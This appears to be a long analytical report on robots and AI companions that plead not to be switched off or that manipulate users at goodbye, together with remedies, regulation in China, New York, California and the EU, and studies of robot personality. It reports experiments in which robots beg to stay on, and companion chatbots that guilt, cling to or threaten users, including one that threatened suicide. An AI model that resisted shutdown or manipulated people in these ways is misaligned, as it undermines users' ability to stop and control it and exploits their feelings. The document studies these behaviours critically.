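Horstmann and colleagues think the plea confused people. Those who had heard Nao talk about its birthday had already found some way to make sense of personal remarks from a robot. For those who had heard only "Your answer has been recorded", the plea was the first sign of emotion and contradicted their impression of the robot, so they needed time to work out what was going on. The stress ratings also suggest puzzlement more than distress, because the functional conversation made people like Nao less, and people who liked it less reported less stress afterwards.

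I find this plausible, but nobody measured what the participants were thinking. The average of 14.4 seconds comes from about 14 people, whose times varied so widely that a few very slow ones could account for much of it. Technology enthusiasts hesitated longer than others when the robot objected, perhaps because they wanted to see what it would do next. The times also exclude people who never tried to switch Nao off. If the sociable robot's plea persuaded its most reluctant listeners to leave it on, only the quicker ones were timed. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many left it on, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

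Giving a robot a plain personality does not prevent people from becoming reluctant to stop it. If a rehabilitation robot that had counted a patient's arm lifts for weeks suddenly said it was scared of being switched off, the therapist might well pause to wonder whether it had a fault. A robot that runs on a language model could say this without anyone having planned it.

### When the instruction is explicit

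Horstmann's participants could leave the robot on without disobeying anyone. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) instead told 106 students in Hungary, before the task began, to turn Nao off at the end. As each student was about to do so, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

Thirty-five of them, or 33%, did not turn Nao off. This figure includes both students who did not want to and students who told the experimenter, who sat behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured the undecided students that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it. According to the paper's description of the procedure, everyone eventually switched it off, so the 35 are better described as having stopped to object or ask than as having refused.

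Participants took an average of 19.6 seconds to decide. *Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, a doctoral thesis on these results, adds that even the quickest group took about eight seconds. Since Nao pleaded with everyone, these times can't be compared with times for a silent robot.

Students who felt tenser after the plea, or less comfortable with Nao in general, were more likely to leave it on. So a plea may work partly by making people uneasy, even if they aren't fond of the robot.

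Őrsi and colleagues also gave some students authority to approve or forbid each of Nao's moves across a board, while in another group student and robot guided each other as equals. Fewer supervisors than equals left the robot on (28% versus 34%), but the difference was not significant. Supervisors who rejected the plea did so faster, while those who went along with it took longer. Formal authority may make an operator's decision clearer, but it does not guarantee that she will switch the robot off.

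Everyone in Bartneck's experiment switched the robot off, but a third of the Hungarian students at first did not. One possible reason is that Bartneck's participants had just received the order and were alone with the robot, while the Hungarian students had heard their instruction before the task and had somebody to ask. Asking lets a person put off the decision without refusing, and many carers and parents would have the same option at home.

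### Protest against other commands

Gordon Briggs, Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues at Tufts University study robots that object to commands in general. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had people command a robot that protested verbally and was either a small humanoid or a non-humanoid. The robot's appearance did not significantly affect what people did or how much agency they attributed to the robot. Makers can't count on a non-humanoid body to make a robot's pleas harmless.

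*When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, reports evidence that a robot's verbal protest can be effective even when it isn't spoken aloud. If so, muting a robot will not help much if its screen still displays "Please don't".

The Tufts group has good reason to want some protests to succeed, because people will sometimes give robots commands that the robots shouldn't carry out. If someone tells a robot to drive forward while a toddler is sitting in front of it, the robot should object and the person should listen. "There is a child in front of me" is a more useful objection than "I'm scared" because it gives the operator a fact that she may have missed and can check.

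There is rarely a good reason not to switch a robot off, since stopping is usually the safe choice. Exceptions include a robot that is carrying hot soup or standing halfway up a staircase.

### Guilt at parting

Some of the AI toys described earlier acted dismayed when testers wanted to leave. The best experiments on such behaviour used text chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues audited companion apps and found manipulative replies to more than a third of goodbyes. They also tested these replies separately in an experiment where adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies.

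After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9 messages. Of the five manipulative answers, this one is most like a robot's plea, and it had the weakest effect. The strongest was a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, after which people stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

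Guilt did not explain any of these effects. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43% the person replied politely, and one told Jessie to take care of itself too. Others were less kind, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

De Freitas and colleagues point out that a 15-minute chat may be too short to produce guilt, and longer relationships can look quite different. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes users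 of the app Replika who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle, and adds that companions can make this worse by saying they are hurt or afraid. These accounts show that some users feel guilty about leaving a companion, but a few interviews and forum posts can't show how common this is.

The chatbot results may not carry over to robots. Only 12% to 23% of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, depending on the service, contained a farewell, so a chatbot often has no cue to respond to. The owner of a robot usually has to walk up to it and touch it to switch it off, and a robot with a camera could start pleading as soon as a hand approaches the switch. Cutting a robot's power can also look like doing something to it, whereas closing an app leaves the companion as it was. This may be why compassion was the most common reason for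 leaving Nao on, after only ten minutes with it, but no experiment has directly compared a robot with a chatbot.

One tactic would also be far more serious coming from a robot with arms, because the robot could actually hold on to somebody. In one of the six on-screen answers, Jessie described grabbing the user by the arm and said, "No, you're not going." About a third of the people who kept writing after this answer objected to it, more than for any other manipulative answer, but an even larger share replied politely.

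The hint about one more thing, by contrast, relies only on words and the listener's curiosity, so I expect it to work about as well for a robot as for a chatbot.

### How much the reluctance matters

In Horstmann's experiment, people took about ten seconds longer to switch off the functional robot when it objected. That delay can be long enough for an accident. A robot rolling at half a metre per second would travel five metres in that time, which could take it to the top of a staircase.

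But in all of these experiments the robot was harmless and nothing depended on stopping it quickly. People would probably act much faster if it were about to hurt someone, as the staff did with the thrashing humanoid in Beijing. The participants also had never owned the robot or lived with it. Somebody who has talked to a companion robot every evening for three years may find its plea much harder to ignore.

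Some of the hesitation may have little to do with sympathy. The plea itself may make participants wonder whether the robot is faulty, or whether the experimenter is testing their kindness. Some may just think it rude to interrupt a speaker, even a Nao robot. Participants who have just heard that the computer is saving data might also leave the robot on to be safe, but that can't be the main explanation in Horstmann's experiment, because the people with the silent robot heard the same announcement and 41 of 42 switched it off.

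I worry less about emergencies than about situations where stopping the robot can always wait another minute. A tired man might let his companion robot go on talking because it sounds hurt whenever he silences it. A family might leave a robot on overnight because nobody wants to be the one who upsets it. Each delay is trivial, but over months the robot's displayed emotion comes to determine when people switch it off.

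### Removing the plea

The simplest remedy, and the one with the best evidence, is for the robot not to plead. In Horstmann's experiment, 30% of people left the robot on when it objected, compared with 2% when it said nothing. Makers can still give the robot a friendly character. When Nao stayed silent, people switched off the sociable version about as quickly as the functional one, at least after ten minutes of interaction.

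Makers can design software that doesn't manipulate users who try to leave. Flourish, a wellness app that De Freitas and colleagues included for contrast, gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends that the software show no jealousy, abandonment, neediness or distress when users disengage. China has gone further with a rule against obstructing a user's exit, which the next section covers.

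As with other limits, an instruction in the persona prompt is not enough to keep the robot from pleading. A safer stop control cuts the model off, clears any plea from the screen and triggers the safe state described earlier, with a neutral face and a prewritten goodbye. The robot can still give one plain warning, for example that it is carrying soup, as long as this does not delay an emergency stop.

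### A calmer way to switch off

A robot can look as if it is dying even if it never pleads. Oberlender and Erel (2025) tested this in *It was Tragic* with an industrial robotic arm that has no face or voice. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm leaned in and seemed to follow their work, and then each student pressed its off switch.

For half of the students, all the motors lost power at once, as they do in most robots, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 students described the movement with words such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors lost power. Seventeen of these 20 used neutral terms such as "going to sleep". Several students who had seen the collapse suggested, unprompted, that the arm should lower itself slowly or fold up.

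So a few seconds of movement can prevent an unpleasant ending. But students who saw the gentle version also rated the arm as more likeable, more intelligent and more animate (3.09 against 2.68 on a five-point scale for animacy). Bartneck and colleagues think people hesitate to switch off a robot because it seems partly alive. If they are right, a robot that appears to fall asleep gently could be slightly harder to switch off the next time. Oberlender and Erel measured reactions to a single shutdown, so nobody knows whether this happens, or whether the robot becomes easier to switch off because people no longer dread seeing it collapse.

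A careful designer could make the shutdown movement smooth but not cute. The arm could fold into its parking position while a light fades, without a yawn or a sigh. In an emergency, the robot should make only the movements needed to stop safely.

The robot can also tell its owner what switching off does. Bartneck told Popular Science that people are especially hesitant to switch off a robot when it would lose its memory or personality. For most robots, an ordinary shutdown erases neither, so a truthful message such as "Switching off. Everything is saved" would remove that worry.

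Permanent endings are harder because something really does disappear. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more than 80,000 posts about endings with AI companions in five online forums, and reports that no major companion platform has deliberately designed an ending. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s, as a precedent. Some well-kept Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved out instead of dying. A robot could also have a cheerful ending when its owner gives it away, as long as the story doesn't convince a child that the robot is living somewhere else.

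### Giving the control to somebody else

A third remedy is to give a stop control to someone outside the conversation, such as a nurse at a desk or a parent in the next room. The robot isn't addressing that person, and if their screen shows its status instead of its face, they don't see the sad expression.

No study here has tested this arrangement. The nearest evidence comes from the Hungarian experiment, in which an experimenter behind a partition helped undecided students by reassuring them in one sentence. This suggests that an outsider can help without touching the robot, by confirming that it is all right to switch it off.

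An outsider also knows less about what is going on. She may stop the robot just as it is calming a frightened child, or fail to notice that someone wants it to stop. To judge the situation she would need to watch or listen, which would reduce the user's privacy. Many people who own a companion robot also live alone, so nobody else is there to hold the switch. The outsider's switch should therefore only supplement the user's own.

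Where no such person is available, a timer can be a partial substitute. In the afternoon, the father could set the robot to say good night and shut down at eight, so nobody has to switch it off while it is talking. Horstmann and colleagues suggest comparing robots that shut themselves down with robots that people have to switch off every time.

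## What laws and standards require

Makers of robots that simulate emotion, for example by pleading at bedtime, now have to consider the law as well as ethics. China has regulated AI companions since July 2026, and strict new rules for children start in New York in January 2027. Lawmakers wrote these rules for AI companions, toys or AI in general, not specifically for robots that simulate emotion, so a maker's obligations depend on which of these categories its robot fits.

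### Which robots China's rules reach

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction came into force on 15 July 2026. Article 2 covers services for the public in China that use AI to imitate a natural person's personality, thinking and style of communication, and that provide continuing emotional interaction (City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, 2026). Customer service, question answering, work assistants, teaching and scientific research are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

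The Measures do not mention robots, but their definition fits a robot like Poketomo, which has a human-like character and chats through a language model. It probably doesn't fit Moflin or aibo, which imitate animals. A tutoring robot is exempt while it only teaches, but may lose the exemption if the child comes to confide in it.

The December 2025 draft of the Measures covered "products or services", but the final version covers only services. A robot that gets its replies from a server clearly depends on a service. A toy is harder to classify if it runs its model offline and its maker has no further contact with the buyer.

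It may also be unclear which company has to comply, since one may build the robot, another may write its persona prompt and a third may rent out the model. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, criticise the Measures for not making clear whom they regulate and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

The vague scope has already had consequences. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that China's two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down user-built characters around the day the Measures took effect but kept their general assistants. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives. A robot maker that reacted the same way could delete the character from thousands of robots overnight and leave each owner with only a general assistant.

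### Two bans on talking toys

New York and California have decided to keep some talking toys off the market for several years.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 24 November 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| In force | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 |
| Age the toy is for | 12 or younger | Under 16 |
| AI that makes a toy illegal | Remembers the user, asks unprompted about feelings, and keeps up a personal conversation | Talks in a human-like way, can meet social needs, and can sustain a relationship |

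The text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), gives no start date, so the state's usual date of 1 January applies. Both laws ban making and selling the toys but not owning them, so families can keep the ones they have.

New York's ban, *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes its definition of an AI companion from an older law, *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025). Under that definition, a system is an AI companion only if it meets all three conditions in the table. A toy bear that remembers a child and chats about her day, but asks how she feels only if she raises the subject, therefore seems to remain legal in New York. A maker could use this gap to avoid the ban by removing a toy's unprompted questions about feelings. The same bear is probably illegal in California.

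Neither ban covers the 2023 Furby, which has only fixed phrases, or Moflin, which cannot talk. A talking robot for 14-year-olds is legal in New York but not in California. Both bans also exclude a companion robot that its maker designs and sells for adults, even if a grandchild plays with it every weekend.

California exempts stand-alone smart speakers only if they do not sustain a relationship with the user or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. A children's speaker with a crying face could therefore lose the exemption. Legal rules rarely depend on a device's emotional effect on its user, as this one does.

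Governor Kathy Hochul said New York's ban would protect children from toys that could "manipulate their feelings", among other dangers, according to Anews' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years over child safety* (2026). The Toy Association, which represents the industry, opposes moratoriums and would prefer to study whether the products are safe, according to ConsumerAffairs. It has also written safety guidelines for makers. California's retailers' association opposed that state's proposed ban, according to a California Legislature analysis. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) calls the ban overly broad and argues that it would deny children potentially beneficial technology and discourage innovation.

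The complaint that the bans are too broad has some force. They treat a toy that says a friendly goodbye the same as one that begs the user to stay, so a maker that fixes its toy, as Miko's did, gains nothing under them. However, some toys' limits failed only in long conversations, and a quick safety check would miss those failures. A pause would help if regulators used it to develop a better test. But the successive texts in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) show that lawmakers dropped an interagency study that was in the first version. The ban could therefore expire in 2032 before anyone has gathered the evidence that both sides need.

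### Limits on what a robot expresses

A second New York law goes further into the simulation itself. Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers generative AI that converses in writing or sound and adapts to the user. It therefore applies even to systems that nobody markets as companions, as The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) points out. With users under 18, the system may not:

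- suggest that it is alive or experiences human emotions
- imply a personal relationship with the user
- present anything as its personal opinion
- make emotional appeals or flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions without being asked
- encourage the user to keep secrets about their conversations.

This would remove most of the character from many companion robots, since "I missed you" suggests an emotion and a relationship, and even "I like jazz" is a personal opinion. Gabbo could no longer call itself "a happy little bot", though it could still answer a child who says he is sad.

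The law also bars the system from using personal matters with a child if it learned them more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. A robot that comforted a girl about her dead hamster on Monday could not ask her about it on Tuesday. This rule makes it harder for a robot to exploit a child's personal information, but also harder for it to be considerate.

The law will also affect adults, because a company has to apply the limits to everyone whose age it has not checked. For example, a 70-year-old's robot is not allowed to say it is happy to see her until the company has confirmed that she is an adult.

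It is less clear whether the limits apply to a robot's facial expressions. The law covers the outputs of generative AI, so it does not stop a robot like Kismet, which runs on hand-written rules, from looking heartbroken. If a language model chooses the expression, as in Mishra's experiment, a heartbroken face is arguably an output that suggests human emotion, so the same expression could be legal on one robot and illegal on another.

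Some of the law's terms may also be hard to apply. The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes that the law leaves "emotional appeals" and "flattery" undefined. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Boston 25 News, that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, "Great drawing!" could be flattery or encouragement, depending largely on whether the praise is deserved.

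China's content limits protect adults as well as children, but depend more on the consequences. Article 8 of the Measures bans pandering to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful interests. In City-Yuwa's wording, the first ban requires damage to relationships as well as dependence or addiction, while Just Security reads either one as enough. Under City-Yuwa's wording, the clause might not protect a widow who talks only to her robot but already had no friends.

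Article 10 partly fills the gap. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A regulator could easily prove such a goal if a company's product plan called for more nightly pleading. It would be harder to prove if the pleading occurred only because a language model reproduced a pattern from its training text.

The Measures also prohibit content for children that may cause extreme mood swings. This comes close to limiting how strongly a robot can display emotion, but it depends on the child's reaction. A quiet "You forgot me" could break the rule, while loud sobbing could comply if the child finds it funny.

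China also restricts opinions. Article 8 bars content that opposes core socialist values or incites people to split the country. New York's law instead depends on whether a robot presents a view as its own, not on which side the robot takes. Miiloo's remark about Taiwan would be acceptable to China's regulators, and it might not fall under New York's ban on personal opinions because the toy presented it as a fact.

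Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. A robot that persuades a child to stay up for ten more minutes would rarely reach the threshold of significant harm, though one that did so every night for a year might.

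The EU AI Act regulates machines that read human emotions more strictly than machines that display simulated ones. It bans AI that infers emotions from faces or voices in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A classroom robot in the EU may therefore display sadness, but its software normally may not use a camera to infer whether a pupil is sad.

### Telling people it is a machine

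China, New York and the EU all require companies to disclose the AI to users. In China, providers must make clear that the user is dealing with AI and not a person, repeat this prominently when someone shows signs of excessive dependence, and remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours during it. The notice can be spoken, which suits a robot without a screen. Article 50 of the EU Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires disclosure unless the AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person.

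These duties were designed for chatbots and fit robots awkwardly. Few people will mistake a knitted ball or a plastic head for a human. In Horstmann's experiment, some students gave in to Nao's plea even though they could see it was a robot, so knowing that something is a machine evidently does not remove its emotional pull.

A robot's owner may not know whether a person is listening or choosing the robot's words, and none of these provisions specifically requires a company to reveal a hidden operator. New York's notice could mislead a user, because "You are not communicating with a human" stops being true when an operator starts typing the replies.

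### Stopping on request

China has the clearest rule on letting users end an interaction. Under Article 19, a provider must offer an easy way to exit and stop the service promptly when a user asks, for example through an on-screen window, by voice or with a keyword. The provider may not obstruct the user's exit by continuing the conversation. The draft listed buttons and keywords, and the final text adds voice control, which matters when the robot is across the room. The draft also limited the duty to services offering emotional companionship, but the final version applies it to every service the Measures cover.

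In China, a robot that answers "Stop" with "But I'll be lonely!" therefore breaks Article 19 even if no one can show that the plea caused harm. This makes the article much easier to enforce than the bans on manipulation and dependence. A tester can say "stop" a hundred times in different voices and count how often the robot protests.

But the rule requires the *service* to stop, and a robot can keep expressing itself after the conversation ends. If it falls silent, hangs its head and follows its owner to the door, it is unclear whether the service has stopped. A regulator could reasonably treat this behavior as continued interaction, but the Measures do not mention movement or facial expressions.

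New York has no equivalent right to a prompt exit, though its ban on emotional appeals should stop a robot from pleading with a child. Similar laws take effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027. They restrict certain manipulative tactics aimed at minors, including messages that simulate abandonment, as Just Security reports. In the EU, a plea is illegal only if it meets the AI Act's demanding test for manipulation.

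China also requires providers to warn users before discontinuing a service, or to publish an announcement promptly if they cannot give advance warning. Such a rule would have given Jibo's owners time to prepare but would not have kept the robot running.

### When someone is in danger

The biggest change between China's draft and the final Measures concerns human intervention. Article 11 of the draft would have required providers to have a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers would also have had to report on these takeovers in their safety assessments.

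The final Measures drop the duty to have a human take over the conversation, so a program can conduct all of it. Article 13 requires providers to respond to extreme mood swings with calming content and encouragement to seek help. If a user's life or health is clearly at risk, or the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene with measures such as offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The safety assessment now covers "intervention management" instead of human takeover. Providers still need content-management staff.

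The final rule covers more situations than the draft but guarantees less human attention in the most serious ones. Requiring a person to take over the robot would also have had drawbacks. A stranger would suddenly be speaking through a robot in someone's bedroom, perhaps while it kept its usual smile, and staff would have had to be available all night. Contacting a daughter or neighbour brings in someone who can visit, but it helps less if the user is hiding from that person. For example, a teenager who is afraid of his father may need a trained stranger more than a call to his father.

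New York does not require a human to take over either. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* describes a duty to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer the user to a crisis service, but the user still has to contact that service.

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which can include a companion robot that infers emotions from its owner's face or voice. Article 14 requires that people can understand such a system, override its output and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar control. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

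### Technical standards

Two international standards cover parts of the problem. IEEE 7014, which an engineers' association published in 2024, covers "emulated empathy" in systems that recognise, respond to or simulate emotional states. It sets out ethical practices for developers designing and using these systems. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and it sets no numerical limit on sadness or anger.

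The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots, excludes toys, and concentrates on physical hazards such as collisions. Its revision addresses service robots more broadly. An engineer can use the standard to design a stop function that keeps a robot from falling on anyone, but it gives little guidance on simulated emotion, such as a terrified expression as the robot stops.

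China is trying to connect its rules for conversation with those for physical robots. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, places the Measures alongside a new national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. It describes a layered framework covering conversation, virtual characters and physical bodies. A talking humanoid may have to satisfy both the conversational and the physical rules.

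### One robot in three markets

Suppose a company sells Olo, a knee-high robot with a language model and an expressive face, as a companion for adults. Olo remembers people's troubles, greets them with "I missed you" and acts sulky when they ignore it. A grandmother buys one, and her ten-year-old grandson visits every weekend. The table assumes that the company knows the boy's age and has verified his grandmother's.

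| Situation | China | New York, from January 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olo tells the boy "I missed you" | Illegal if it fosters harmful dependence | Illegal | Legal unless manipulative and likely to cause significant harm |
| The grandmother says "stop" and Olo begs to continue | Illegal | No specific ban | Same test as above |
| She tells Olo that she wants to die | Company must intervene and alert her contact | Olo must refer her to a crisis service | No specific duty to call anyone |
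| Olo sulks silently all afternoon | No specific limit | Unclear with the boy, no specific limit with her | No specific limit |

If the company instead designed Olo as a toy for ten-year-olds, it could not sell Olo in New York or California once the bans begin. It could still sell the toy in China, with a parent's consent for children under 14, as long as Olo does not pose as a virtual relative or partner. The Measures even encourage companies to develop uses in child care and companionship for older people.

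The company could make one cautious version for every market. It would stop at the first request, claim no feelings, remind people of the time every two hours and store an emergency contact. The rules could still conflict if the boy sits in a corner crying. A provider in China may have to respond to his distress, but New York forbids unprompted questions about a child's emotions, and it is unclear whether crying counts as a prompt. Asking "Shall we get your grandma?" might satisfy both rules.

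The penalties differ greatly. China's maximum fine under the Measures is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. A company could owe the same amount in New York for selling one illegal toy for two days. Chinese regulators can also order a service to stop, which would worry most companies more. Breaking the EU's ban on manipulation can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

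None of these laws and standards limits how intense a simulated emotion may be or how long it may last. They also don't specify how far a personality may drift, whether an update may change it without the owner's consent, or whose instruction prevails when the grandmother and her daughter disagree about Olo.

The lack of a maximum for emotional display is understandable, because there is no common unit for it. Toy safety standards can limit noise because decibels measure the same thing in every toy, whereas a valence of 80 has meaning only within the software that computes it. Regulators would have to measure the display itself, perhaps by asking a panel of viewers to rate it, and the same tearful face might be appropriate at a pet's funeral but manipulative at bedtime. Rules for particular moments would be easier to write. For example, a standard could require that within two seconds of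 a request to stop, a robot is silent, shows a neutral face and makes only the movements it needs to come to rest safely.

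## How users perceive robots with controlled personalities

Researchers ask participants to rate robots, mostly to learn whether participants recognise the trait the designer set, how much they like and trust the robot, and how much agency they attribute to it (roughly, whether it seems to decide for itself). Some researchers also record what participants do, such as how long they stay or whether they take the robot's advice.

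Studies of robot personality collect users' ratings more often than they record users' behaviour. *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions* (Robert, Alahmad and colleagues, 2020) covers 84 studies published up to 2017. Just under a third measured effectiveness, a category that includes liking and attachment, and about a quarter measured trust. About one in six measured whether people complied with the robot's suggestions.

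### The usual questionnaires

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) | Big Five, two items per trait | "Critical, quarrelsome" |
| Mini-IPIP | Big Five, four items per trait | "Have frequent mood swings" |
| Godspeed | Human-likeness, animacy, likeability, intelligence, perceived safety | A five-point scale from "fake" to "natural" |
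| Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) | Warmth, competence, discomfort | How well the word "compassionate" fits the robot |

Psychologists wrote the TIPI and the Mini-IPIP for people, and some items fit robots badly. For example, someone who has only chatted with a robot has to guess how to rate it on the Mini-IPIP conscientiousness item "Get chores done right away".

The names of the scales can also be misleading. On Godspeed's "perceived safety" items, people rate their own state, for example whether they feel anxious or relaxed. A high score means that the robot did not make people nervous, but not necessarily that they believed it would not hurt them.

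A questionnaire filled in after one meeting cannot show whether a robot's character is consistent. If a robot pleads with people to stay at one goodbye in twenty, most people who meet it once will not hear this and may give it full marks for likeability. Average scores can also hide disagreement. A likeability score of 3 out of 5 may mean that everyone was indifferent, or that half the people loved the robot and half hated it.

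### Whether people recognise the trait

People quickly attribute a personality to a robot, even if nobody designed one. In *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience* (2025), Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues showed 50 people a 15-second video of a Nao robot introducing itself as a restaurant greeter. On a scale from 0 to 1, viewers rated the robot high in conscientiousness (0.76) and low in neuroticism (0.23).

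The researchers used this profile as a baseline and had GPT-4o write dialogue for it and for two variants, one more extraverted and one more neurotic. Sixty-six museum visitors each did three well-being exercises, such as naming three good things, with one of the robots. People noticed the changes, but the neurotic robot, which said "um" and expressed worry about coping at work, scored only 0.40 for neuroticism.

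*Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger contrast. The humanoid robot NICO played an art teacher who guesses what people are drawing, and the language model Vicuna made it either agreeable (friendly) or non-agreeable (snarky). After a wrong guess, the agreeable NICO frowned and shook its head, while the non-agreeable one put its hand to its face and looked angry. First, 66 people read a text conversation with one of the two characters. Then 63 people played 12 rounds with the robot.

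Both teams changed one trait at a time, but people's ratings of other traits changed as well.

| Test | Trait the designers changed | Change in that trait | Largest significant change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, text (1 to 7) | Agreeableness, lowered | −2.62 | Emotional stability, −2.06 |
| Becker and colleagues, robot (1 to 7) | Agreeableness, lowered | −2.00 | Emotional stability, −1.88 |
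| Zhang and colleagues (0 to 1) | Neuroticism, raised | +0.16 | Conscientiousness, −0.16 |
| Zhang and colleagues (0 to 1) | Extraversion, raised | +0.15 | None |

In two of these four tests, the side effect was about as large as the intended change. The rude NICO seemed nearly as unstable as it was disagreeable, much like the rude robotic arm in the Genoa study. NICO's angry face cannot fully explain this, because the people who read only text had the same impression.

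Better language models may not remove this effect. People expect some traits to go together, and in humans neuroticism often accompanies low conscientiousness. A designer can try to compensate, for instance by giving a snarky robot a slow, even voice, but would have to test the result on people.

### When the setting has another name for the user

In *Affect-Driven Modelling of Robot Personality for Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions*, Churamani, Barros and colleagues (2020) used two personality settings that do not correspond to Big Five traits. The first, patience, controls how long the robot's mood lasts. The mood decays as e^(−τt), with τ = 0.01 for a patient robot and 0.08 for an impatient one, so after 50 steps the patient robot keeps 61% of its initial mood and the impatient one keeps 2%. The second setting makes the robot either excitable or inert, depending on whether it learned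 from videos of intense or subdued emotion.

Thirty-one people bargained with the robot NICO over 100 points, which they could exchange for sweets. NICO opened with an offer of at most 20 points. Whenever a person refused, it asked why, read their face and voice, updated its mood and made a new offer. After 20 refusals, nobody got anything. Everyone played once against a version without a personality and once against a version with one. The personality was patient and excitable for 16 people and impatient and inert for the other 15.

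People rated the inert, impatient robot as more generous (p = 0.018) and more altruistic (p = 0.033), and the patient, excitable one as more persistent (p = 0.034). These impressions had some basis in the bargaining, where the impatient robot offered at least half of the points to 80% of its opponents and the patient one to 62%. But the people who accepted a deal got about the same from both robots, 43 and 45 points on average.

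Users perceived the level of patience that the designers had set as stinginess or generosity. Labelling a robot "impatient" in its settings menu would therefore mislead its owner, who would find the robot generous. Settings menus would be more useful if they named the behaviour that users see.

Churamani and colleagues compared the robots on ten characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and none of the three significant results would remain significant after a strict correction. The record of the offers also supports the generosity result, which makes it more believable than it would be from its p-value alone.

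Godspeed ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. Churamani and colleagues point out that both robots used the same words and facial expressions and differed only in their offers. A personality that affects only decisions can thus change how people judge those decisions without changing their general impression of the robot.

### Liking, mood and performance

Agreeableness had a large effect on how much people liked the robot. They rated the agreeable NICO 3.8 out of 5 for likeability and the non-agreeable one 2.48, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. They also felt somewhat safer with the agreeable one (3.57 against 3.14).

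Participants' behaviour hardly differed between the two robots. They scored 6.6 points with the agreeable robot and 6.4 with the rude one, and reported similar motivation. They spent slightly longer with the rude robot (17 minutes against 15.5), but this difference was not significant.

Becker and colleagues assigned NICO's personalities to players at random, and the two groups scored nearly the same. This is better evidence about whether agreeableness improves performance than the correlation behind the researchers' suggestion that it may, which is that players who perceived NICO as more agreeable scored higher. Scoring well could easily have made NICO seem more agreeable, because the friendly NICO raised its arms and gave a thumbs-up after each correct guess, so players who drew well saw these gestures more often.

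People enjoyed the well-being exercises most with the extraverted Nao, rating the overall experience 5.91 out of 7, compared with 4.88 for the neurotic version and 4.70 for the baseline. Ten people called the neurotic robot human-like, and one said it seemed "like a person who was trying to get by in the world". People also reported more pleasant feelings, more energy and a stronger sense of control after exercises with either the extraverted or the neurotic robot, but not with the baseline.

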